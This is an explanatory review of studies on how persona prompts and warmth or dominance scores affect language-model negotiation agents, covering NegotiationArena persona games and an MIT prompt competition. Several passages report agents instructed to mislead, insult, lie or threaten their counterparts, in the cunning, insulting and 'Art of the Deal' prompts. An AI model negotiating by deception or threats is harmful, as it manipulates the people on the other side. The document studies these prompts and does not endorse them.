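# How far prompts and personas change the way language models negotiate

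## What an instruction can change in a negotiation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can bargain in writing. A person or firm tells the model what is for sale and on what terms, and the model exchanges messages with the other side, a human or another model, until they agree or give up. Companies already use software for some of their negotiating. In 2022, for example, Walmart began using a platform from the firm Pactum for supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled individually (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*).

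A negotiation agent is a model that bargains under written instructions on behalf of someone, called its principal. Some instructions state facts, such as the highest price the principal will pay. Others assign a style, and a principal may well expect a "tough" agent to get a better price than a "friendly" one. Experiments testing this expectation have produced different results, partly because they measured different things.

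### Setting up an agent

The agent starts from a system prompt, which the model receives before the first message and the other side does not see. In the buying and selling game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains a goal, a role, a stock of goods or money, a valuation and a line on "social behaviour" that states the assigned style. The seller owns one item that cost 40 units of an invented currency to produce. The buyer holds 100 units but will pay at most 60.

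Other experiments combine the same elements differently. The buyer's prompt in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) marks the top price as confidential. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a house buyer's prompt gives both a target price of $225,000 and a walk-away limit of $235,000. For a competition at MIT, Vaccaro and colleagues built each system prompt from three parts: a preface that begins "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", then the role and scenario, then the advice a human competitor had written. In pilot tests, the preface made the agents follow that advice more closely.

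After that the two sides take turns. In Jeon and colleagues' game, the seller opens. On each turn, an agent writes some private reasoning and a message to the other side, and then proposes terms, accepts or rejects. An acceptance makes a deal. A rejection, or ten turns without an acceptance, ends the game in an impasse, without a deal.

### The terms of bargaining

A reservation price is the worst price a party will accept, such as 40 for a seller whose cost is 40, or 60 for a buyer who will pay at most 60. The prices between these two form the bargaining zone. At a price of 50, each side gains 10; at 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5. Each party's gain is the value it claims, and the sum of both gains is the value created.

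When the parties negotiate only over price, every deal in the zone creates the same total gain of 20, so one side's gain is the other's loss. This is distributive negotiation. Suppose they also negotiate over delivery, and early delivery is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. A deal at 54 with early delivery then gives each side 12, for a total of 24. Negotiation over several issues, where trades like this can benefit both parties, is integrative.

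A competent agent sometimes leaves without a deal. If the buyer's ceiling were 35, for example, the zone would be empty. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them bargain with a simulated counterpart. It deliberately includes cases where the zone is empty and counts an agreement in them as an error.

A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, determines what it gets if the talks fail. If a shop would buy the seller's item for 45, selling to the buyer at 42 would be a mistake even though 42 is above cost, so a sensible seller would raise the reservation price to 45. The BATNA is part of the seller's situation, but the seller chooses the reservation price, so an agent can set it wrongly and an instruction can change it. In their price games, Vaccaro and colleagues measured value claimed relative to the BATNA because it was the more objective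 benchmark. The prompt template in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) makes the two equal by always letting the agent trade with the market at its reservation price if bargaining fails.

A negotiation also affects how satisfied each party feels. A buyer who pays 50 may feel fairly treated or cheated, and negotiation researchers measure this with a questionnaire about the outcome, the process and the relationship. The counterpart's score is called its subjective value. When the counterpart is a language model, the score comes from the model's answers, and it is unclear how well those represent anyone's satisfaction.

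### Wording, moves and outcomes

An instruction about style may affect the wording, moves and outcomes of a negotiation. Wording is the tone and politeness of the messages. Moves are the first offer, the size of the concessions, and the decision to accept or walk away. Outcomes are the price, the share of talks that end in a deal (the deal rate) and the subjective value. These layers are easiest to tell apart when the software records them separately. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), each turn produced both a message and a structured action with an optional price, so the researchers did not have to infer an agent's strategy from its prose.

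An instruction can change a model's wording in a negotiation without changing its moves. A model can write "I'm afraid I really must insist" and then drop its price by 5. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap outside negotiation. In *The Personality Illusion*, they assigned personas to language models, gave them personality questionnaires and then set them behavioural tasks. A prompt for an agreeable persona strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness, but had no detectable effect on whether a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma after reading that a user disagreed. Holding a moral opinion is different from holding a price, so this finding is a reason to check whether a persona changes a model's moves in a negotiation, but it does not predict the result.

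Changing an agent's moves also does not guarantee a better outcome. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate the purchase of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In one condition, the agents had to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Their single turns then looked more strategic, but stating a trade in one turn did not mean they pursued it over many, and the final agreements were no more efficient.

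The result of a negotiation also depends on the other party. Eom and Khandwekar ran the same 12 sales in English and in Korean, with the buyer personas translated. The buyers' first offers were almost identical in the two languages, yet buyers with a "headstrong" persona reached a deal in 34.0% of the English talks and 59.7% of the Korean ones. Across all personas, the difference arose later in the talks, mostly because the Korean-language sellers conceded more. An opening offer may therefore reveal little about how a negotiation ends. Because the instructions and the conversation changed language together, the experiment cannot show whether the translated persona or the language of the talks was responsible.

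An instruction can also affect the price without changing the offers of the model that receives it. If a seller's friendly messages lead the buyer to concede sooner, the seller gets a better price.

### When a higher price is not a higher payoff

A tough agent may get better terms in the deals it closes and close fewer of them. To compare it with a warm one, a principal needs an average over all the talks, including the failed ones:

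average payoff = p × v + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the deal rate, v is the average payoff when there is a deal, and b is the payoff when there is none. Zhang and colleagues use the same decomposition with b set to zero.

In an invented example, a tough seller closes 60% of its talks and gains an average of 12 per sale (an average price of 52 minus the cost of 40). A warm seller closes 90% and gains an average of 9. If an impasse is worth nothing, the tough seller averages 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 per negotiation and the warm one 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the seller can instead sell to the shop for 45, an impasse is worth 5. The tough seller's average then rises to 7.2 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.2, and the warm seller's to 8.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The tough seller now does better, although neither agent bargains any differently. Their averages are equal when b, the value of an impasse, is 3.

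Experimenters therefore partly determine the answer when they decide what an impasse is worth. In the MIT competition, an agent without a deal received zero in the price games and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the games with several issues. Vaccaro and colleagues counted value as the gain over the BATNA, so a zero means that the agent got only what its alternative was worth. The tough seller in the invented case still wins if the shop's 5 is subtracted from every payoff, with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 against 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the warm seller.

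The formula also shows why a study that reports only the prices of completed deals can mislead. A seller who refuses every offer below 50 will have an average gain of at least 10 even without persuading any buyer to pay more, because the average excludes the lower-priced deals the seller turned down. Eom and Khandwekar found this problem in their own data. Agreed prices were much lower in Korean than in English, but only two of the 12 sales produced agreements under every combination of conditions, so they did not treat the gap as proof that buyers get better prices in Korean.

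The deal rate alone is also a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents and found that the leading models all had deal rates near the maximum but differed in how much of the available gain they captured. Interpreting the MIT competition also requires both measures, because its warm agents closed more deals but claimed less in each.

### Warmth and dominance

Psychologists who study interpersonal behaviour usually describe toughness and friendliness on two scales instead of one. Their model, the interpersonal circumplex, places a person on a horizontal axis of warmth and a vertical axis of dominance. Warmth covers friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs. Dominance covers assertiveness, firmness and advocacy of one's own interests. The axes are independent, so a person who is high on one can be high or low on the other.

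A seller can be warm and dominant ("I know this is a stretch and I'd love you to have it, but the price is 55") or cold and dominant ("55, take it or leave it"). It can also be warm and yielding ("If 45 is easier for you, let's do that") or cold and yielding ("Fine. 45."). A study that compares only "nice" with "aggressive" agents changes warmth and dominance together, so its results cannot show which of them mattered.

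Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose assigning agents positions on these axes, such as a warmth of 50 out of 100, and mapping the results. People are hard to study this way because they tend to treat empathy and assertiveness as alternatives, so the human evidence on warmth is patchy. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which warm communication hurt economic results in distributive bargaining and another in which displays of positive emotion helped to close deals and win concessions. They expect AI agents to hold an assigned position more steadily than people do, but that may not be true where an assigned persona weakens over a dialogue (persona drift). They also caution that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal a step from 70 to 80.

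The axes cover bargaining moves as well as wording. In the MIT competition, a prompt counted as dominant if it dealt with matters such as how to set an anchor (a first offer meant to pull the final price towards it) or how to use one's BATNA. A link between dominance and price in that data may therefore be due as much to bargaining technique as to a forceful manner.

### Personas and procedures

A persona prompt assigns a character or manner, such as "cutthroat" or "warm", and leaves the model to work out what such a negotiator would do. A procedural instruction specifies the steps, such as opening at 58, never going below 45 and conceding less each time. The system prompt in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) is mostly procedural. It sets hard limits, requires a sequence of checks before each decision and advises making each concession smaller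 than the last.

Many prompts mix personas with instructions. Eom and Khandwekar's "headstrong" buyer is nominally a persona, but its instructions are to anchor on the target price and concede slowly. If this buyer opens low, the model has followed an instruction about opening offers, so the result is weak evidence of how the word "headstrong" alone would have affected its behavior.

An instruction's effect may come largely from the action it names. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested ten personas in three investigation games with identical rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in how the agents gathered information as the persona did. The personas that stayed recognisable across stories were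 mostly those whose descriptions pointed to an available action, as "prefers learning through conversation" points to talking. When the researchers removed such words from one of these personas but kept its psychological content, its consistency across the stories fell by 95%. The games did not involve bargaining, but by analogy "concede at most 2 per turn" should have a more consistent effect from one sale to another than "be firm".

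### The control and the goal

Suppose sellers with a tough prompt average a price of 54 and sellers with a friendly prompt average 46. We can't tell from this gap of 8 how much each prompt changed the price. If the same model averages 53 when its instructions don't mention style, the tough prompt raised the price by only 1 and the friendly prompt lowered it by 7. If it averages 47, the tough prompt raised the price by 7 and the friendly prompt lowered it by only 1. A model's default is how it bargains when its instructions don't mention style or strategy, and only a control condition without a persona can measure it. Jeon and colleagues ran one alongside their six personas.

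Even a control inherits the rest of the prompt, and small features of that prompt can strongly affect the results. Eom and Khandwekar's neutral persona added no text, yet neutral English-speaking buyers who faced a seller in no hurry reached a deal only 11.1% of the time. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer walked out, typically after treating its target price as a hard limit. A persona that only made buyers treat the target less strictly would have looked like a much better negotiator by comparison.

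The other difficulty is that an instruction about manner may change what the agent is trying to achieve. In Jeon and colleagues' game, the "cutthroat" buyer is instructed, in a single sentence, to apply aggressive pressure and to seek "the least ZUP possible" (the game's currency). Their altruistic persona is willing to sacrifice its own gains. An altruistic seller that ends up with a low price may have bargained exactly as instructed, in which case the price doesn't measure its skill.

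"Be ruthless" has the same ambiguity, which can change the deals an agent accepts. Suppose an agent values a deal at its own gain plus w times the other side's gain. An ordinary self-interested seller has w = 0 and accepts a final offer of 49, which gains it 9 and the buyer 11, because 9 is better than nothing. A seller that takes ruthlessness to mean beating the buyer might have w = −1. It values the same offer at 9 − 11 = −2 and rejects a deal its principal would have wanted. At w = 1, every price between 40 and 60 is worth 20 to the seller, so it has no reason to resist any of them. To test manner alone, an experimenter would have to state the goal in the same words in every condition and vary only the style. Even the circumplex does not automatically separate manner from goal, because Vaccaro and Curhan map warmth onto concern for the other party and dominance onto concern for oneself.

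## Seven personas in a one-price buying and selling game

Jeon and colleagues took their game from NegotiationArena, a software platform on which language models bargain with one another. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built the platform and tested four models on it in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Their buying and selling game already had the same cost of 40, ceiling of 60 and invented currency. Without personas, most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average.

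Bianchi and colleagues then tried two personas on GPT-4. In the "desperate" prompt, they told it to fake desperation and beg. In the "cunning" prompt, they told it to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Only the agent that moved second had a persona, and it always faced a GPT-4 without one. Each pairing played three games, with 80 rounds of each.

According to their abstract, pretending to be desperate improved an agent's payoff by 20% against standard GPT-4. They don't tie this figure to a particular game, and it probably doesn't come from the buying and selling one. If the default buyer paid about 41 here too, it gained about 19. A 20% improvement would raise that to almost 23, which is more than the full width of the bargaining zone, 20.

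In another game, two players split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The cunning player got the larger share in 82% of the rounds that had a winner, but its average payoff was only about $49, almost the same as without a persona, because more of its talks collapsed.

### Six models and seven conditions

*Mimicking Human Emotions* (Jeon and Suh, 2024) extended the buying and selling game to six personas and a control, using four OpenAI models. Aggressive and self-centred personas did better than altruistic and cooperative ones. The larger study by Jeon and colleagues, from November 2025, used the same seven conditions with six models from four companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

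The competitive persona opens high and presses for quick concessions. The cunning one may exaggerate or mislead, and the selfish one concedes only for a clear reason. The desperate persona pleads. The cooperative persona looks for an agreement that suits both sides, and the altruistic one will give up its own gains. The researchers wrote three different prompts for each persona so the results would depend less on any one phrasing.

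Each side had either a persona or the control. Six seller models, six buyer models and seven conditions on each side make 6 × 6 × 7 × 7 = 1,764 combinations. The study has 1,737 rounds, or about one per combination. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller, and a price below 50 counted as a win for the buyer.

| Persona | Seller's average price | Change from control | Seller's win rate | Buyer's average price | Change from control | Buyer's win rate |
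|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | +8.42 | 65% | 46.38 | −4.61 | 63% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | +7.54 | 64% | 47.04 | −3.95 | 62% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | +4.03 | 51% | 49.04 | −1.95 | 55% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | −0.04 | 44% | 46.74 | −4.25 | 61% |
| Control | 47.54 | – | 33% | 50.99 | – | 48% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | −3.66 | 16% | 52.39 | +1.40 | 42% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | −3.91 | 15% | 52.33 | +1.34 | 44% |

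The competitive persona got the best average price in both roles. In a zone of 20, a seller with this prompt gained about 16 on average, compared with 7.5 for the control.

Most personas moved the price about twice as far when given to the seller as when given to the buyer, possibly because the seller makes the first offer. In a version of the game with varying costs and ceilings, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the first price GPT-4 named and the final price. A persona that makes the seller open higher could therefore affect the whole negotiation, while a buyer's persona only takes effect after the seller has named a price. Jeon and colleagues did not report opening offers by persona, so their results don't test this explanation.

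### Where the default lies

The tough personas moved prices further from the control than the kind ones did. For sellers, the competitive prompt raised the average price by 8.42 and the altruistic prompt lowered it by 3.91. For buyers, the competitive prompt lowered the average price by 4.61 and the altruistic prompt raised it by 1.34. On a scale from the kindest persona (0%) to the toughest (100%), the control seller is at 32% and the control buyer is at 23%.

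The seller results are weaker evidence than they appear that these models are accommodating by default and therefore change little when asked to be kind, because the default price was already near the floor. A control seller at 47.54 can lower its price by 7.54 before it reaches its cost but can raise it by 12.46 before it reaches the buyer's ceiling. The altruistic prompt lowered the price by 52% of the available room, and the competitive prompt raised it by 68%. Measured this way, the competitive prompt still has the larger effect, but the gap is much smaller.

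Buyers are a better test because their default price of 50.99 is near the middle of the range. The competitive prompt lowered the price by 4.61, or 42% of the possible decrease, and the altruistic prompt raised it by 1.34, or 15% of the possible increase. The published tables have no margins of error, but the spread between winning and losing prices implies a standard error of roughly 0.8 for the difference between two personas. The competitive effect is far larger than that, but the altruistic effect may be due to chance.

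The prompts may also not have been equally strong. "Cutthroat" is an extreme word, and an equally extreme altruistic prompt might have moved the price further. For sellers, the selfish persona, which is milder than the competitive one, raised the price by 4.03, about as much as the altruistic persona lowered it. So for sellers, the asymmetry comes only from the competitive and cunning prompts.

Calling default agents "accommodating" also requires a comparison, because two of them haggling over one price can't both be soft. The control agents did slightly worse than the average agent, both as buyers and as sellers, but four of the six personas they faced were self-interested.

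The side that does better by default has also changed since 2024. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran NegotiationArena with its original prompts and no personas, using models available in late 2025. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargain against a copy of itself and varied the width of the bargaining zone from 10 to 90. The seller did better in narrow zones, including the usual width of 20, where default buyers had the advantage in 2024. The buyer did better only once the width reached about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Cosentino and colleagues, by contrast, found sellers more accommodating overall when models negotiated a car sale over many terms. Default behaviour measured in one role, game and generation of models is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another.

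A more recent experiment suggests that default agents still settle for less than they could get. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the buying and selling game on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the main condition, one side's agent could consult a user, played by another language model, before and during the talks, and the user had to approve the deal. That side's payoff rose by an average of 35.8%, and by at least 24.9% for every model. If the default were an even split, the average rise would take that side's gain from 10 to about 13.6.

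The content of the user's messages seems to have mattered more than the user's presence. Across all seven games in the study, a user who only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain, while one who contributed only at the start produced about half the full effect. Pan and colleagues did not test personas, but their result fits the idea that a default agent can get a better price if someone pushes it to.

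### Personas compared with models

A principal can change the prompt or change the model, and the same 1,737 rounds allow a comparison.

| Model | Seller's average price | Seller's win rate | Buyer's average price | Buyer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.05 | 68% | 46.12 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 53.65 | 64% | 49.57 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.52 | 60% | 46.46 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 49.98 | 42% | 49.70 | 50% |
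| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.73 | 8% | 52.03 | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.07 | 5% | 51.86 | 42% |

For sellers, the gap between the best and worst persona was 12.3, and the gap between the best and worst model was 15.0. For buyers, the gap was 6.0 between personas and 5.9 between models. Choosing a persona therefore mattered about as much as choosing among these six models. Without Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gap between seller models falls to 11.3.

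Jeon and colleagues also tried to separate the influences statistically. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict a round's price from the two models and the two personas. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose the average price is 49. Learning only that the seller is competitive raises the predicted price to 56, learning only which model the seller uses raises it to 53, and learning both raises it to 58. The persona adds 7 if we learn it first and 5 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The model adds 4 or 2, so its value is 3. The two values add up to 9, the full difference between 49 and 58.

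The competitive persona had an average Shapley value of +7.33 for sellers and −2.71 for buyers, and the cunning persona had +6.24 for sellers. These values are measured against the average round, not the control, so +7.33 isn't the gain from adding the competitive persona to a plain prompt. They add little information beyond the simple averages, since competitive sellers got 6.7 more than the overall average price of 49.3 and competitive buyers paid 2.9 less. The two measures should agree closely when every persona meets nearly the same mix of models and opponents.

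The analysis doesn't show whether the persona or the model mattered more, because Jeon and colleagues published no Shapley values for the models. We can make a rough estimate from the averages in the two tables. If we add the variance between personas in both roles to the variance between models in both roles, personas account for about 43% of the total and models for 57%. This estimate ignores how much a persona's effect differed between models, which was considerable. By the researchers' measure, personas shifted the seller's price over a range of 13.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 5.1 with GPT-4 Turbo.

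How much of the variation in results each factor explains depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used a Shapley method to divide up the variation in how a buyer and a supplier shared their gains. Patience, the cost of delay that the prompt gave each side, accounted for 90% of the explained variation. The model's capability, the type of buyer and the choice of first proposer accounted for the rest. Liang and Xu count patience as a prompt choice because a principal can give its agent a level of patience that differs from its own real cost of delay. But the prompts set patience as a number rather than describing a manner of bargaining, so the 90% is weak evidence about personas.

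The model's maker also mattered a lot in their experiment. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Stronger models also got better prices in Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings. Jeon and colleagues' comparison could also have come out differently if they had tested six models of similar strength or six milder personas.

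### Draws, sales below cost and a missing goal

Jeon and colleagues count a round in the persona game as a draw if it ends without a deal or with a deal at exactly 50. All 96 draws have a recorded price of 50, and the persona averages match the overall average only if they include these draws. The price averages may therefore treat failed negotiations as fair splits, even though a failed negotiation earns neither side anything.

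The ranking holds even if every draw was really an impasse worth nothing. The average gain would then fall from 15.96 to 15.60 for competitive sellers, from 7.54 to 6.66 for control sellers and from 3.63 to 2.83 for altruistic sellers. But because a draw could be either an impasse or a deal at 50, we can't calculate a deal rate from the tables. Competitive sellers drew in 4% of their rounds and control sellers in 9%, which might mean that toughness led to fewer failed talks or just to fewer deals at 50. The data therefore can't confirm or contradict the result of the MIT competition, where warm agents closed more deals.

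The prices near the seller's cost are a more serious concern. Gemini 1.5 Flash sellers averaged 40.07, including 16 wins above 50 and 16 draws at 50, so they must have averaged less than 39, which is below cost, in the 262 rounds they lost. A seller that does this has failed to understand or obey its limit, so its average price is a poor measure of how softly it bargains. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a related mistake in GPT-3.5, which seemed to read the cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get in about a fifth of its buying and selling games.

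The average winning prices are also extreme, at 41.35 when the buyer won and 59.53 when the seller won. Either one side took almost all of the gain in most rounds, or some agents agreed to prices beyond their limits, which made the averages more extreme. In the first case, few rounds would have ended near the control seller's average of 47.54. A competitive prompt would then mainly have changed how often the seller took nearly the whole gain, from 33% of rounds to 65%. A principal with a single item to sell would get either nearly all of the gain or almost none of it, largely by chance.

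The control is also weak because its prompt may not ask for the best possible price, whereas the competitive buyer's persona does. In the example that Jeon and colleagues print, the seller's goal is to sell for ZUP and the buyer's is to buy with ZUP, with the cost and the ceiling listed alongside. Unless another part of the prompt asked for the best price, a control buyer may have settled early because it wasn't told to hold out. Some of the 4.61 that the competitive buyer saved could then come from that instruction, which a polite agent could follow equally well.

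In the same example, the desperate seller's instructions include "Beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which looks like a mistake because it makes sense only for a buyer. The model still acted as a seller, opening at 80 and begging the buyer to pay more. But if other desperate sellers had the same text, it might help explain why desperation saved buyers 4.25 and gained sellers nothing.

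Finally, each persona's average combines rounds against opponents from all seven conditions. Prices were highest when competitive or cunning sellers met altruistic or cooperative buyers, a pairing that a principal can't arrange. For a principal whose agent will mostly meet default agents, the results against the control alone are more relevant, but they come from only about 35 rounds per persona. The experiment by Bianchi and colleagues avoided this mix of opponents because the opponent never had a persona.

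### Newer models

All six models are from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same persona comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Ríos and colleagues found that the choice of model still mattered among newer models in the game with a cost of 40 and a ceiling of 60. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led in both roles in the persona game. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. First offers still predicted final prices when costs and ceilings varied, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, so personas should still work on these models if they work by changing the opening offer.

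The closest test of personas uses a different price game. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models buy products from an Amazon price dataset. The seller was a mid-sized Qwen model from 2025 with either a neutral prompt or a begging, insulting or unyielding persona. Software stopped it from selling below cost. The researchers measured the share of the bargaining zone that the buyer kept in completed deals.

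As the buyer, GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting kept 43.8% of the bargaining zone against the neutral seller, 41.9% against the begging one, 13.9% against the insulting one and 1.6% against the unyielding one. In a zone from 40 to 60, the prices would be 51.2, 51.6, 57.2 and 59.7. The insulting seller would thus get 6 more than the neutral one, a gain of the same order as the 8.42 for competitive sellers in the older game. Begging gained almost nothing, much like desperation in the older game.

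The unyielding seller's result is weaker evidence about the effect of manner, because its prompt tells it to refuse nearly all offers. The result also covers only completed deals, which makes a seller that refuses so many offers look better than it is. The insulting seller is better evidence about manner because its prompt asks for threats and harsh language. Liu and colleagues did not test a kind seller, so their experiment can't show whether the gap between tough and kind personas has changed.

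They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen buyer by rewarding it for the share it kept. Training raised its share against the neutral seller from 24% to 84%, nearly double GPT-5.4's. Its share still depended on the seller's persona, falling to 70% against the begging seller, 50% against the insulting one and 13% against the unyielding one.

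## The MIT competition: warm and dominant prompts in 180,000 negotiations

Jeon and colleagues wrote their own personas, tested them in one price game and did not report deal rates. In the MIT competition, by contrast, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions, the agents bargained over whole contracts as well as prices, and Vaccaro and colleagues recorded how often each agent reached a deal as well as what it earned. Warmer agents earned more because they reached more deals, although they usually got slightly worse terms in the deals they made. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT Sloan, that many entrants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

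### The games and the agents

The competition took place in February 2025 and had 278 entrants. About a third had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and about a fifth had no background in computer science. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp before a preliminary round in which 254 agents bargained over a used table. The entrants then saw their results, revised their prompts and practised again. The final round had 197 agents and three games: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each entrant's prompt had to work in any role, such as both buyer and seller.

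In every game, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role. That makes 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations over the table and 197 × 196 = 38,612 in each of the three final games, for a total of 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents.

The chair game resembles the buying and selling game of the last section. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one from a shop for $120. Any price in between was better for both sides than going to a shop, so they had $80 to divide. In the rental and job games, the two sides agreed on several issues at once, and each could earn up to 3,500 points for the terms, based on a scoring sheet.

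All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly because a thousand chair negotiations cost 39 cents, against $4.89 with the larger GPT-4o, and partly because it followed complex prompts closely in pilot tests. They also set its temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a low 0.2 to help it follow the prompts.

The organizers told entrants in advance that they would judge the agents on four criteria: value claimed, value created (in the contract games only), the counterpart's subjective value, and efficiency, which meant using few messages. In the contract games, value meant points. The counterpart agents themselves filled in the questionnaire that measured subjective value.

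### Scoring the prompts

To compare the style of several hundred prompts, the researchers gave each one to GPT-4.5 with definitions of warmth and dominance and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the prompt emphasised each trait. They reminded the model that a prompt can be high on both.

An agent called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. Its author told it to thank its counterparts sincerely and offer them free help. "The Art of the Deal" scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its author told it to lie, threaten and never show weakness. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its author told it to build rapport above all else, but also to open with an extreme offer and exploit whatever the other side let slip.

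One of the researchers checked GPT-4.5's ratings by rating a random fifth of the prompts by hand. Agreement was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is good enough to rank prompts roughly. Like the dominance score, the warmth score covers more than manner. Advice on how to leave the counterpart satisfied also counted towards it, so a high warmth score may partly reflect a different goal.

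The researchers then estimated how outcomes varied with the two scores:

Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ × warmthᵢ + β₂ × dominanceᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is the outcome for agent i in negotiation j, such as the points it earned, and εᵢⱼ is the part of that outcome the two scores don't explain. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference in outcome between two agents that are one point apart in warmth and equal in dominance, and β₂ is the corresponding difference for dominance. When the outcome is whether a deal happens, the left-hand side is instead the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a deal.

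### More deals on slightly worse terms

Between a quarter and more than a third of the talks failed, depending on the game, and agents differed widely.

| Game | Average deal rate | Lowest and highest agent | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | 9% to 96% | 7.4 |
| Chair | 68% | 40% to 86% | 10.4 |
| Job contract | 69% | 44% to 84% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% to 87% | 19.9 |

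Warmer agents reached more deals in all four games. The coefficient per point of warmth in the odds formula was 0.02 for the table and 0.01 for each of the other games. In the final games, an agent with 50 more points of warmth had a deal rate about 8 to 12 percentage points higher. Dominance had no detectable effect on the deal rate in any game.

Vaccaro and colleagues ran the earnings regressions on all talks and then on completed deals only. The coefficients below are per point of warmth or dominance, in dollars for the table and chair and in points for the contracts. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if there were no true effect.

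| Game | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +0.12* | −0.12* | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Chair | +0.06* | −0.02 | +0.06* | +0.08* |
| Job contract | +2.23* | −0.66* | +0.52 | +0.56* |
| Rental contract | +4.52* | −1.79* | −0.33 | +0.20 |

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, agents with 50 more points of warmth earned an extra $3 per chair negotiation, where the average was about $28, and an extra 226 points per rental negotiation, where the average was 1,900. The relationship reverses when failed negotiations are excluded. In completed rental deals, the warmer agent got about 90 points less. This drop was clear in three of the games but not in the chair game.

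The evidence that dominant agents claim more value is less consistent than the usual summary suggests. Among completed deals, dominance had a clear effect in the chair and job games but not in the table and rental games. Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, it helped only in the chair game. In that game, going from 0 to 100 on the dominance scale raised an agent's take by about $8 per deal, a tenth of the $80 available. By comparison, the competitive prompt in the persona game moved the seller's price by 42% of the bargaining zone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jeon and colleagues tested short, extreme personas, while the MIT entrants wrote long prompts with many kinds of advice. Errors in GPT-4.5's dominance ratings would also make the effect look smaller than it was.

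The effects of warmth and dominance seem to add up. When the researchers added a term for the combination of the two, it made almost no difference, so being both warm and dominant had no extra benefit beyond the two separate effects. In the chair game, where both traits helped, the best combination would still have been high warmth and high dominance.

Warm agents earned more in the preliminary round, and dominance didn't help. Yet among 157 people whose agents the researchers could follow across both rounds, average warmth fell and average dominance rose after the preliminary results. The deal rate also fell, from 75% for the table sale in the preliminary round to 68% for the chair sale in the final round. Vaccaro and colleagues think deal rates were lower in the final round because the games were more complex, but the chair sale, like the table sale, involved only a price. Colder agents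 may be part of the explanation, although the two sales also had different alternatives and prices.

### Who gained from an agent's warmth

An agent's warmth helped its counterpart more than it helped the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's two scores to the regression and found that, in the rental game, each point of an agent's own warmth was worth 4.55 points to it, while each point of the counterpart's warmth was worth 6.50. The figures were 2.24 and 2.97 for the job contract, and $0.06 and $0.09 for the chair. Since every agent was the counterpart in half the comparisons, a warm agent gave the other side roughly one and a half times as much as it gained.

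One would expect this if warm agents reach deals that would otherwise have failed but concede a little within them. The other side's gain is irrelevant to a principal who cares only about its own payoff, but it might matter a lot to a firm bargaining against a direct competitor.

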